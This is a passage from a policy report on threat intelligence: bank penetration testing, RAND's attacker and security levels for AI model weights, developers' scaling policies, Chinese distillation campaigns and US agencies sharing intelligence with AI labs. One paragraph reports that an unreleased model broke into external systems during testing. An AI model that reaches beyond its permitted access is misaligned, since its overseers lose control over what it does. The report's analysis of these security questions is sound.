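Banks' use of threat intelligence is harder to judge. In 2024 the regulators found that firms had not integrated it well into their business, and gave some of the lowest scores to how they produced and distributed it. In 2025 firms rated producing and distributing intelligence as their strongest area and exceeded their targets in every category. Banks may have improved, but the 2025 scores came from a different group of firms that assessed themselves, though the intelligence firm reviewed the scores. These firms scored lowest on planning and defining what they needed to know, which the American center's list is meant to help with.

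### Tests in the European Union

The European Central Bank (ECB) and national central banks developed a similar scheme, TIBER-EU, in 2018. Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), the testing phase also begins with threat intelligence and scenarios, followed by an attack on live systems. According to *DORA TLPT*, an online guide to the EU's rules, there were more than 100 TIBER-EU tests before those rules.

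The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms that the authorities select to undergo an intelligence-led test at least every three years. The ECB is responsible for the tests at the largest banks and has adopted TIBER-EU as the method, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ECB issues TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide* (2025). The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework updated to align with DORA* (2025) announced the changes needed to match the law. The detailed technical standards came into force on July 8, 2025, according to TRECCERT's *Threat-Led Penetration Testing (TLPT) Under DORA Is Now in Effect* (2025).

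Testers must spend at least 12 weeks actively attacking, and their scenarios must cover stealing data, tampering with it and disrupting services. Afterward, the testers and defenders must review the attack together, which TIBER-EU previously only encouraged. This should be one of the more useful requirements, because the defenders can learn which alerts they missed and why. A bank that had its first compulsory test in late 2025 may not need another until 2028, so it will be a while before anyone can tell whether the law has made banks harder to attack.

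### Whether commercial intelligence is good enough

CBEST shows that private firms can describe likely attackers in enough detail for testers to imitate them, without the bank's staff needing security clearances. The accuracy of those descriptions is much less clear. A password in a shared spreadsheet will help a teenager as much as a foreign intelligence service, and testers given no threat intelligence might well have found it. As long as banks keep failing on basic precautions, the tests provide little evidence of whether the intelligence firm chose the right attackers.

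A better check would be to count how often GCHQ changed a draft profile and how often those changes led testers to a weakness they would otherwise have missed. If GCHQ rarely changed anything important, commercial intelligence was probably good enough for this purpose. The regulators' annual findings do not include these counts. GCHQ's review no longer appears in the guide, which may mean that the agency had little to add or, equally, that it was too busy.

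GCHQ also had to protect its sources, so it could not always ask for a scenario that only secret intelligence supported. If it then approved the draft without comment, the bank might think GCHQ had confirmed that the list of threats was complete. An agency can correct an error in a profile fairly safely when the right answer is already public, but the firm needs the agency's help least in those cases.

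Banks are also unusually well placed to use commercial intelligence. Criminals constantly attack them for money, and security companies see many of the attacks and sell what they learn. An operator whose likely attackers seldom strike or seldom get caught would have much less evidence to buy.

The bank pays the firms that choose its imaginary attackers and test its defenses, so they have some reason to go easy on it. The guide includes precautions against this. The Bank of England licenses the firms, and they must tell the regulator if they suspect that the bank has excluded a weak system, warned its defenders or pressed for a favorable report. The regulators also strongly encourage banks to change firms between tests. These precautions seem sensible, and the long lists of weaknesses the testers report suggest that they are not very lenient.

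### The attacks that nobody imitates

The scenarios tend to favor well-known attackers. The guide tells intelligence firms to concentrate on what is "probable rather than theoretically possible" and to support it with evidence. This keeps them from inventing far-fetched attacks to impress a client, but there is no evidence of a new method until someone discovers it. Hiring a different firm helps only if it has different sources, because firms that read the same public reports will probably suggest much the same groups. The NCSC's comments on the 2025 tests use Volt Typhoon and the criminal group Scattered Spider as examples, and security companies had already written about both at length.

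The leg up partly makes up for this. Once the testers have a staff account, it matters less whether the intelligence firm guessed correctly how an attacker would get one. The bank can find out whether it would notice an intruder and protect its payment system, even if the real attacker would have used a method known only to a foreign intelligence service. An operator can replace some missing intelligence by assuming that the attacker has already got in. The operator still has to decide what the attacker would do next and how long they could stay hidden, and a test of a few months can't reproduce an intrusion that lasts for years.

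A bank that stops the simulated attacks can easily become overconfident. Suppose a state has many possible ways of attacking a bank and a fifth of them would work. If testers tried three, chosen independently at random, all three would fail about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 51%). If they tried ten, all ten would still fail about 11% of the time. Real scenarios are not chosen at random, and a bank is likely to be best prepared for the well-known attacks that intelligence firms prefer, so stopping every attack may be even less reassuring than in this example.

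A successful test attack is more informative than a failed one because it reveals a weakness the bank can repair. That weakness exists whether or not the intelligence firm picked the right attacker. This is presumably one reason the regulators do not treat CBEST as a pass-or-fail test. The regulators also ask the testers what they could have achieved with more time and resources, which gives the bank an informed guess about attacks nobody tried.

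A commentator quoted in Professional Security's *Bank of England on cyber defences* called the tests "limited point in time assessments" and wanted banks to combine them with automated testing and continuous risk monitoring. Automated tests could catch an exposed password or a missing software fix soon after it appeared, rather than years later in the next CBEST test. That would free the expensive human testers to try attacks where a good profile of the attacker helps.

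## How AI developers describe state attackers from open sources

Nobody writes a design basis threat (DBT) for AI developers, so each company decides for itself which attackers to plan against. The usual starting point is *Securing AI Model Weights*, a public RAND study (2024) of how someone might steal a model's weights. At the time, the most expensive models had cost nearly $200 million to train, but a thief could run a stolen one for less than half a cent per 750 words, approximately.

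RAND's researchers interviewed 32 people. Fourteen worked at leading AI companies, six were government specialists in information security, and most of the others were security professionals from industry or independent AI experts. RAND also thanks several experts by name, including Chris Inglis, a former deputy director of NSA, and Anne Neuberger of the White House. Experts with government backgrounds like these have presumably read classified reports on foreign hackers, and their answers could reflect those reports without revealing them. A developer that relies on the study may therefore already benefit from some classified intelligence, but it can't tell which estimates draw on that intelligence.

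### Five levels of attacker

RAND sorts attacks into five levels of "operational capacity" (OC) based on the resources behind them. The levels apply to operations rather than countries, because the same state can assign ten people to one target and a thousand to another.

| Level | People and time | Budget, up to | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
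| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Major criminal groups and industrial spies; also insiders, who have fewer resources but more access |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, one year | $10 million | Standard operations by leading intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states care about most |

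Each attacker level has a matching security level, from SL1 to SL5. An SL3 system can probably stop criminal groups and insiders, and an SL4 system can probably stop most standard operations by leading states. RAND defines SL5 more cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations. It recommends two independent layers of security for SL3, four for SL4 and eight for SL5. At SL5, the weights would also sit on a completely isolated network except when customers were using the model. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible" and thought that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community.

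The round numbers in the table are thresholds on a scale, not measurements of real operations, but they pass a rough check. RAND credits the top states with more than 100 OC4 operations a year. One hundred operations of the maximum size would require 10,000 people and cost $1 billion. The US Defense Department alone budgeted at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, so the figure is plausible for at least one country.

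### What the estimates rest on

The study lists 38 attack routes, from exploiting unpatched software to bribing employees, planting a job candidate and seizing the building by military force. The researchers looked for a real case of each and found public ones for most. They kept a few routes without a public case if most of the experts who commented thought the route new but likely, or if several testified that states had used it but that the evidence was not public. These exceptions are mainly attacks on AI systems themselves and a few advanced methods that only some states use.

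Because a documented case is evidence only that somebody once succeeded, RAND relied on expert judgment to estimate how feasible each route is for each level of attacker. Experts scored the routes from 1 to 5 on the chance that a single operation would succeed against an average technology company with basic defenses. They then commented on draft scores and discussed them at workshops. Most experts commented on only a minority of the routes, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so the published scores are rough averages.

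Eight routes scored 1 for the three weaker levels but higher for OC4 or OC5. These eight matter mostly to developers worried about foreign intelligence services, not just criminals.

The scores for states, the most expensive attackers to defend against, are the least certain. Experts agreed fairly well about what criminals can do and much less about OC4 and OC5. They disagreed particularly about whether states have large stocks of zero-days (software flaws that the maker doesn't yet know about) and about attacks that infer secrets from a machine's physical emissions. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

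The scores also combine ability with willingness, because experts had to consider whether the attacker would go ahead given the cost and risk. An outsider can learn something about a state's abilities from past attacks, but has much less evidence of what risks it would take for a particular model.

RAND's scores could overestimate or underestimate attackers. RAND disregarded experts who called an attack infeasible for a group that had already carried it out. It had no equivalent way to catch overestimates, since the absence of a public case proves little about attackers who hide their work. But RAND also gives good reasons to think it may have underestimated states. Many of the national security experts said the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. States can also reuse tools they have already paid for, so the cost of developing an attack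 overstates the cost of using one.

Open evidence can still give useful rough figures. OpenSSL, a program that protects a large share of internet connections, had 21 reported high-severity flaws in nine years, about 2.3 a year. If a state found half of them three years before anyone reported them, it would know of three or four unreported flaws at any time. Both assumptions are guesses, but an outsider can reasonably conclude that a capable state has some secret way into widely used software.

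The public evidence on the size of states' cyber efforts varies in reliability. RAND cites a count of 231 cyber operations by US spy agencies in 2011, which newspapers got from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. For China, it relies on a remark by the FBI director that implied more than 175,000 hackers, and for North Korea on an alleged share of the military budget. The American figure comes from the government's own records, but the other two could easily be wrong by a large factor.

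### Protecting research ideas

A foreign state might prefer to steal the methods for building models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the earlier RAND study to new techniques and design knowledge. It keeps the same five levels of attacker and lists 44 attack routes. Six are new, including surveillance from outside a building, reading over someone's shoulder, and drawing out secrets in conversation.

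Twenty experts were consulted, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten remotely. They were most worried about human intelligence, meaning attempts to get secrets out of people. They also rated several routes of attack as feasible even for an amateur, including exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees. Developers can start closing these routes without a classified briefing.

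Ideas are harder to protect than weights because employees carry them in their heads. The proposed measures therefore focus mainly on dividing up knowledge so that no single person can give away everything. At the highest level, researchers could not work across the most sensitive divisions, would need a clearance or equivalent vetting, and might have to live on site. Such rules would slow research, so before adopting them a company would want good reason to believe that a state was recruiting its staff.

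The experts disagreed about physical security. Some who came from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and rooms shielded against stray radio signals were worth the money. Those who had worked in intelligence mostly considered them essential against states. The intelligence veterans may have known of operations that the others had not heard of, or they may have been used to shielded rooms after spending their careers in them. A developer that can't see the evidence has no good way to tell which explanation is right.

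### The attackers that developers say they plan for

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has been the most explicit about state attackers, and its position has changed several times. In October 2024 it said that ASL-3, its security standard for more dangerous models, had to stop criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, employees, and state programs that use broad, untargeted methods. It did not include state operations aimed specifically at Anthropic.

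In May 2025 Anthropic revised its ASL-3 security standard, describing the test as strong protection against "non-state attackers." The revision excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state from the threats the standard covers. Earlier versions had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic therefore relaxed the standard in the same month it began applying it to some of its models.

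The company mainly feared that large numbers of people would get an unrestricted model and use it to make chemical or biological weapons. It thought this more likely to happen through a trick that got around the model's restrictions than through theft, and only a few employees could have stolen the weights anyway. This argument is reasonable for amateurs, and intelligence on how often states recruit employees would have changed it little. But it doesn't address what a state might do with a stolen model.

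Anthropic (2026) rewrote its entire Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in February. It said some safeguards it had once envisioned, such as making models highly resistant to misuse by states, would be difficult or impossible for one company to achieve alone, and cited RAND's judgment of SL5 to illustrate the scale of the problem. The earlier policy had committed it to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, the company now argues that some of its old commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because otherwise it might fall behind.

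Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8, and Anthropic still listed it as the latest version on December 2. It separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The recommendations for the industry depend on what a model can do:

- If a model could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, developers should guard against opportunistic theft of the weights.
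- If it could replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones, they should have security roughly at SL4.
- If it could automate or dramatically speed up AI research, theft should not make anyone significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, including teams "backed by top-tier states." This would again probably mean roughly SL4.

The last recommendation seems too weak for the attacker it names. A model that could automate AI research would be among the most valuable things a state could steal, so a leading state might well make the theft a top priority. That would make it an OC5 operation, while SL4 is meant for standard operations. Anthropic leaves some room for interpretation by tying the requirement to the strongest plausible attackers, and it would be odd to require a level of security that nobody knows how to reach. But a reader could easily take SL4 to mean protection from any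 state.

In its plan, Anthropic doesn't promise to defeat any particular level of state attacker. The company intends to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. For models that can automate research, it also plans "moonshot" projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers, and will log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for threats, including suspicious behavior by insiders.

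Under the policy, developers would not have to treat attackers bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime as threats to each other's weights. The list of attackers would then depend partly on who had joined the regime and whether they complied with it, and a government agency might know more about that than a company would. Anthropic also lists national security restrictions among its reasons for redacting its published risk reports, so a classified briefing could change its assessment without readers learning why.

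Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, also refers to RAND's levels. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it recommended SL2 for models that could give significant help with weapons of mass destruction, SL3 for those that could greatly accelerate AI research and SL4 for those that could fully automate it. Like Anthropic, it addressed these recommendations to the industry and warned that its own adoption might depend on what others did. RAND has published which attackers each level is supposed to stop, and even SL4 leaves out the most serious state operations.

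OpenAI bases its requirements on what a model can do. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI will not release a model with "High" capabilities until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a "Critical" model needs safeguards even during development. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, explains that High capabilities in biology and chemistry, cyberattacks or AI self-improvement trigger security controls. It adds that OpenAI had not yet specified its response to Critical capabilities. These thresholds indicate when security must improve, but they don't identify the attackers it must stop.

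eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework after an unreleased model got into external systems during testing. The company also tightened network access and permissions across its research systems. It made these changes in response to its own model's actions, but they should also hinder foreign spies.

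### What two leaks revealed

Leaks from inside hacking organizations offer a rough test of outsiders' guesses about them. In August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing tools it had obtained from the NSA. In February 2024, someone posted internal files from i-Soon, a Chinese company that hacks for the police, intelligence services and military.

Outsiders already knew a good deal about the NSA. In December 2013, *Der Spiegel* published a catalog of NSA tools for breaking into firewalls and other equipment from major manufacturers. In February 2015, the Russian security company Kaspersky described an exceptionally skilled group, active since at least 2001, that many experts believed was the NSA.

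The tools published in 2016 confirmed this picture and added details that outsiders could not have worked out. They affected specific firewall products, and Cisco found that one of them used a flaw the company had not known about. The newest files dated from 2013, about three years before the public saw them. In April 2017 the group released tools for attacking Windows. Former officials told the *Washington Post* that NSA had used one of these for more than five years. Microsoft had fixed the flaw behind that tool in March, but many users had not installed the fix. In May, the WannaCry attack used the same flaw and infected about 200,000 computers in 150 countries.

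In 2015, an outsider could have correctly assumed that NSA had secret ways into common firewalls and operating systems, but would have had little hope of naming the products or the flaws. At least one rival probably knew more than the public. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a Chinese group had been using versions of some NSA tools since March 2016, months before the first leak.

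Outsiders had again been right about the general arrangement in the i-Soon case. In 2021, US prosecutors alleged that Chinese intelligence officers used a front company to employ hackers. In October 2023, the small research group Natto Thoughts used a Chinese lawsuit to link i-Soon to Chengdu 404, a company whose employees US prosecutors had charged with hacking in 2020.

The leak contained more than 570 files, including contracts going back about eight years. It showed targets in at least 20 foreign governments and territories, and staff who complained about low pay and worried about losing contracts. US prosecutors later alleged that i-Soon charged Chinese agencies between $10,000 and $75,000 for each email account it broke into. Many of these jobs would have had budgets closer to OC2 or OC3 than to OC5. Assuming that every Chinese attack involved a thousand elite specialists would have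 greatly overestimated this company. But a foreign ministry that wanted to know whether i-Soon had targeted it had to wait for the leak, and its documents might have been stolen years earlier.

Both cases suggest that outsiders can get the kind of threat right but learn about particular tools and targets years late. But the test has two weaknesses. Snowden's earlier leak helped outsiders a lot in guessing correctly about NSA, and there may be no comparable leak from the services that most worry an AI developer. Leaks also come from organizations that failed to keep their secrets, so they reveal less about the most careful ones.

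### How far a cautious assumption can go

Developers can choose many defenses without knowing an attacker's current tools. They can assume that a state has a secret way into any common product and then limit what an intruder can do once inside. British banks test this kind of defense when they give their hired attackers a working staff account.

The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, so RAND recommends hardware that caps how fast data can leave the system that stores them. A two-terabyte file would take about 23 days to copy at one megabyte per second, and more than six years at ten kilobytes per second. The cap works the same way however the intruder got in. Experts disagreed about whether developers could set the limit low enough without disrupting legitimate use, but developers can test that themselves.

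Assuming that a state can do anything is least helpful near the top of the scale, because it gives a developer no reason to prefer one defense to another. RAND's SL5 was not yet achievable, so the developer has to settle for something weaker and decide which attacks it won't defend against. Open sources are a poor guide to that decision in three ways.

A firewall that looked safe last year may now be a state's preferred way to break in. The NSA leaks suggest that the public might not find out for three to five years. Knowing sooner would help a developer decide which product to replace first, though extra layers of security should reduce the damage in the meantime.

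A company can monitor what its employees do on its computers, but it can't see a foreign intelligence officer befriending one of them at a conference. A government agency might know that a particular state was trying to recruit AI researchers. This knowledge could justify strict limits on who may see which research, which a company would be reluctant to impose on suspicion alone.

RAND's scores apply to a single operation, so the total risk also depends on how many times a state tries. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 8.6% after nine attempts and 26% after 30. An outsider who judged a state's skill perfectly could still be far off about the overall risk without knowing how often the state will try.

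An agency may not know these things either, as NRC's analysts found with nuclear plants. A briefing might reduce a developer's uncertainty very little and still make its executives overconfident.

### When a briefing would change the decision

Suppose a developer must choose between two defenses. Defense A costs 20 units. Defense B costs 100 and also stops one kind of state attack that defeats A. A successful theft would cost 1,000. If p is the chance of such an attack during the model's useful life, A has an expected cost of 20 + 1,000p, while B always costs 100, so B is worth buying if p is above 8%.

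If the chance estimated from open sources is between 15% and 40%, the developer should buy B, and a more precise figure within that range would not change the decision. If the estimate is between 2% and 30%, A could be the better choice, and a briefing might help the developer decide between them.

Even then, the briefing may not be worth much. If every value between 2% and 30% is equally likely, the average is 16% and the developer would buy B without a briefing. A perfectly accurate briefing would show a chance below 8% about a fifth of the time, and the developer would then save 30 units on average by choosing A. The briefing is therefore worth about 6 units. It is worth more if the developer thinks the true figure has a three-quarters chance of being 2% and a one-quarter chance of being 30%, perhaps because the risk depends on whether one state has taken an interest. The average is then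 9%, just enough to justify B, and learning the true figure is worth 45 units.

The developer also needs to know how well B works. If B stopped only half of these attacks, the break-even point would rise to 16%, just above the bottom of the 15% to 40% range, so even that range would not quite settle the question. Experts who can't agree on whether any system would hinder an OC5 operation are unlikely to agree on what share of attacks B would stop. An agency that attacks foreign networks itself might give a better estimate, which could be more useful than a report on who is planning to attack.

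The cost of a theft matters as much as its probability.

| Cost of a theft | Break-even chance | If the range is 2% to 30% | If the range is 15% to 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 32% | Buy A | A briefing could matter |
| 1,000 | 8% | A briefing could matter | Buy B |
| 5,000 | 1.6% | Buy B | Buy B |

A developer and the public may belong in different rows. If a foreign state quietly copied a model, the company might lose some business, while other people bore the risk of whatever the state did with it. Suppose the loss is 250 to the company and 5,000 to the country. For any chance of an attack between 2% and 30%, the company would do better with A and the country with B. Intelligence about the likelihood of an attack would not resolve that disagreement, but a subsidy or a legal requirement might.

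## What US intelligence agencies now share with AI developers

By December 2026, US intelligence agencies were sharing some classified intelligence with leading AI developers. The publicly known information mainly concerns China's AI industry, and much less is known about what agencies share on spies who might break into American laboratories. Political Wire's *CIA Sharing Secret Intelligence with Top AI Companies* (2026) quotes a Washington Post report of December 8 that the CIA was giving leading companies some top-secret intelligence on China's AI work. On the same day, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats* (Lotz, 2026) reported that NSA said it was working with the laboratories against foreign intelligence services. The quoted passages do not describe what NSA tells the laboratories.

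### The sharing center, section 6601 and NSPM-11

President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) for AI. DHS was to set it up with the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models for the Commerce Department. Cybersecurity Dive quotes its purpose as "to promote the sharing of AI-security threat information and intelligence." The center was intended for all critical industries, so its members could include hospitals concerned about tampering with their diagnostic software as well as companies protecting their model weights.

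The center made slow progress. In February 2026, Nick Andersen, then CISA's top cybersecurity official, described an "ongoing policy dialogue" and said he knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026).

IT-ISAC, the technology industry's existing sharing center, responded to the plan with *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*. IT-ISAC had an obvious interest in recommending existing centers, but the electricity industry's experience supports the recommendation, since utilities took years to trust their own center, E-ISAC. A center for AI developers alone would also struggle to keep its members anonymous. When E-ISAC removes a name from a report, the victim could be any of hundreds of utilities. If only five or six companies train the most advanced models, each could often guess which rival had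 reported a theft.

In December 2025, Congress gave NSA the narrower job of writing guidance on defending AI technology from theft by hostile states. US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025), part of the annual defense act, requires the guidance to identify weaknesses in advanced AI that such states could exploit, and the parts of the supply chain and development process that would help them most. The guidance must also include ways to detect attacks and recover from them.

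The section does not require NSA to describe the attacker. The agency could satisfy it with a list of weak points and remedies, leaving developers to guess how many people a foreign service would assign to target them and what tools those people have. NSA's director chooses who receives the guidance and may publish it "at unclassified or classified levels." The director could therefore release a public text and protect the details, much as the nuclear regulator does, or issue a wholly classified guide that most of a company's engineers could not read. The section sets no deadline and gives NSA no power to enforce the guidance.

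The broadest instruction to share came six months later, in White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), a presidential memorandum of June 5 known as NSPM-11. Section 4(c) gave the Defense Department, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and NSA 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to protect the country's most advanced AI. The partnerships "may include sharing threat intelligence." They may also include:

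- exercises in which government and company teams attack the company's AI systems together;
- help with vetting staff;
- joint research on security that companies cannot undertake alone;
- better physical and cyber protection for data centers;
- technical support like that which defense contractors receive.

The memorandum required the agencies to develop partnerships, but its use of the word "may" allowed them to do so without sharing any threat intelligence. An excluded company could not sue, because the memorandum creates no enforceable rights.

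Help with vetting could be valuable because an agency that knew an applicant had been meeting a foreign intelligence officer could advise the company against hiring them without revealing its source. However, an innocent applicant might never learn of the accusation and so have no chance to answer it.

Section 4(c) gives no role to the FBI or DHS, although the FBI investigates foreign spies inside the US and would usually have to act on a warning about an employee. The agencies it names must coordinate their dealings with companies only "when practicable," so a developer could hear from several of them separately.

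The 120 days ended on October 3. The memorandum does not require the agencies to publish anything about the partnerships, and outsiders have no simple way to tell whether the agencies met the deadline. NSA's December statement confirms that some collaboration existed by then, but the passages Lotz quotes do not name any companies or give a starting date.

Executive Order 14409 mainly moves information from companies to the government. It established a voluntary framework under which developers let agencies examine their most capable models up to 30 days before release. Agencies can learn from these examinations which models would be most valuable to a thief, but developers learn much less about who might try to steal them.

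### The public warning about distillation

In September 2026, NSA, CISA and the FBI published a joint advisory about Chinese companies copying American models by distillation. The agencies called the tactics "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" (Kelley, 2026, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*).

A company can distill an American developer's model without breaking into the developer's systems. It opens accounts, usually under false names or through a reseller, sends a great many questions, saves the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The questions may also be designed to reveal how the model reasons, as Townsend (2026) noted in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*. The weights never leave the developer's computers, so the cap on outgoing data that RAND recommends would not stop distillation.

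The developers had found much of this themselves, because the evidence was in their own records. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI had all reported such attacks, according to *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, by the America First Policy Institute. The institute traces wide public awareness of the problem to 2025, when the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model and reports suggested that OpenAI had evidence of copying.

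In one of the most specific disclosures, Anthropic in February 2026 accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its models. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might reach in a month or two. A single account may therefore look ordinary, so the developer has to spot related questions across thousands of accounts.

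Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, followed with a memo on the campaigns in April 2026. He warned that the campaigns let copiers strip out a model's security protections, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The same month, Mahmood (2026) told the House's China committee about the problem in *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, citing the companies' own disclosures. The three agencies issued their advisory about five months later.

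Each developer sees only its own customers, but an agency could still discover that one reseller was dividing its questions among four developers, and might also know who was paying the reseller. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the China committee published a joint report after a seven-month inquiry that included classified briefings. They stated that federal investigations had found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts. Such a government finding gives a developer firmer grounds for refusing a profitable customer, even if the developer already knew most of the details.

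But the advisory is about customers, so it mainly helps developers decide which accounts to block. A developer would learn little from it about whether to shield its offices against stray radio signals, or how many of its researchers a foreign service might try to recruit.

### What the NSA and CIA contacts cover

NSA said in a statement on December 8 that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports," and described its work with the laboratories as defending against foreign spies while advancing research that improved national security. DiMolfetta (2026) noted in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* that the agency did not say whether it had asked AI companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research, as the press had reported that week.

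NSA had reason to care about that research. Six days earlier it had warned that unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, according to The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*. NSA protects American codes and breaks foreign ones, so it has its own interest in what the laboratories discover and publish. A developer might reasonably wonder which of these interests a visiting NSA official was serving. Even if the official's warnings about spies were accurate, that doubt could make the developer more cautious about what it says in return.

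The CIA briefings seem to involve more sensitive material. They include top-secret intelligence, whereas DHS's clearance program for company staff stops at Secret. So some company staff must hold higher clearances, or the CIA must have arranged special access for them.

The Post reports that the briefings are meant to help American companies maintain their lead over China. That goal requires different intelligence than helping them keep out Chinese spies.

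| Intelligence about | Decision it helps with | Public evidence that developers receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation campaigns | Which accounts to block | The September advisory |
| China's AI progress | What to research, how fast, and which methods to guard most closely | The Post's report on the CIA briefings |
| Foreign spies' tools, skills and staffing | Which defenses to build | None specific; NSA may be sharing some |
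| Particular employees or applicants | Whom to hire and what access to give them | NSPM-11 permits help with vetting, but no case is public |

Intelligence on China's progress has some defensive value. Suppose the CIA tells an American developer that Chinese laboratories have repeatedly failed to reproduce one of its training methods. The developer would then know that a thief would probably want that method most, and could let fewer people see the details. It would still not know whether the thief was likely to bribe an engineer or attack a supplier.

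Chinese models can also be tools for attackers. The House Homeland Security Committee described a test in September 2026 of the newest model from Zhipu, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights. An American developer found that the model could build complete programs for breaking into computers about as well as Mythos Preview, which its maker had judged five months earlier to be too dangerous for general release. Because any hacker can download the Zhipu model, the test is in a sense an assessment of attackers' capabilities. But the developer tested a public product and had no help from a spy agency.

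Developers can already identify much of the security work they need to do from unclassified evidence. On December 4 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were at or just below RAND's third security level. That level should stop criminals and insiders but not a leading intelligence service. A company below it has known gaps to close, regardless of what the CIA tells it. A company close to the fourth level would face harder choices and might gain more from a briefing on what a particular service can do.

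### The policy against passing on trade secrets

The Post presented the CIA briefings as an apparent break with US spy agencies' long-standing policy against giving American companies foreign trade secrets to make them more competitive.

Officials debated whether to share intelligence with American companies after the Cold War, when manufacturers were losing ground to Japan and the agencies were looking for new work. Robert Gates, then CIA director, opposed the idea. He liked to quote one of his officers, who said he was prepared to die for his country but not for a company.

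President Obama put the policy in writing in January 2014, after the Snowden leaks. His directive on signals intelligence, PPD-28, let agencies collect foreign trade secrets only to protect national security and barred them from doing so to give American businesses a commercial advantage. President Biden repeated the rule in a 2022 order. In September 2015, Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would hack companies to steal trade secrets for its own industry. The policy let American officials condemn China for stealing industrial designs without giving up spying on the Chinese government.

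Giving foreign trade secrets to American companies would also create practical problems for an agency. It would have to choose which companies got them, and the others would have a legitimate complaint. Many large companies have foreign owners, factories or partners, so it is not always obvious which count as American.

The CIA could argue that its briefings fall outside the rule. The Obama and Biden orders restrict the purposes for which agencies may collect signals intelligence, but contain less on how an agency may use a report it already has. The CIA may have collected its material for an ordinary national security purpose, following the progress of a military rival. It could also argue that keeping American AI ahead is itself a national security purpose. Section 4(e) of NSPM-11 lends this some support, since it makes foreign AI that threatens US "economic security, and strategic competitiveness"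 a priority for collection. But the section provides for sharing the findings with allies and does not mention companies.

How convincing this is depends on what the CIA passes on. A warning that a Chinese laboratory will soon have a model that can find software flaws by itself would help American developers and their customers prepare. But an account of how the laboratory trained the model would save an American rival some research, which is the sort of help the policy rules out. The published excerpts don't show which kind of information the companies received.

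The policy doesn't create this difficulty for intelligence about spies, because a report that Chinese intelligence officers are approaching a company's engineers at conferences contains no trade secrets. If agencies withhold such a report, the more likely reason is that sharing it could endanger their sources.

### Espionage cases and what companies find for themselves

Most of the known cases at AI companies involve insiders. In January 2026 a jury convicted Leon Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Feith told the House Intelligence Committee in *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age* that Ding had stolen over 2,000 pages of Google's internal AI documents while quietly setting up a company in China. According to prosecutors, Ding began uploading the files in May 2022, and Google did not question him until December 2023. Pasting the contents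 into a notes program and saving them as new documents helped him avoid notice.

OpenAI found a "sophisticated recording device" in one of its San Francisco offices around September 30, 2026, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026). Associated Press' *Employee Arrested After Listening Device Found in OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) reported that police arrested an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, and that the company fired him. He has been charged but not convicted. A hidden recorder could serve a personal or commercial purpose, so the device alone does not show that a government was involved.

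OpenAI found the recorder without a classified briefing, but it would need government help to learn whether anyone had paid for it, because a company can't obtain a suspect's bank records or watch a foreign consulate.

In the fall of 2026, a scandal developed over Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and a suspected Chinese spy. Anthropic told investors that people had applied for jobs there under false identities and that it expected more to do so. It also warned that hostile states could pressure employees after they joined. All these cases are known because somebody noticed something, so they are a poor guide to how often spies succeed.

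The companies have responded partly by hiring people who used to work for the agencies. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, summarized a Financial Times report on these efforts:

- OpenAI has hired from the CIA. Its head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and a former head of NSA, Paul Nakasone, sits on its board.
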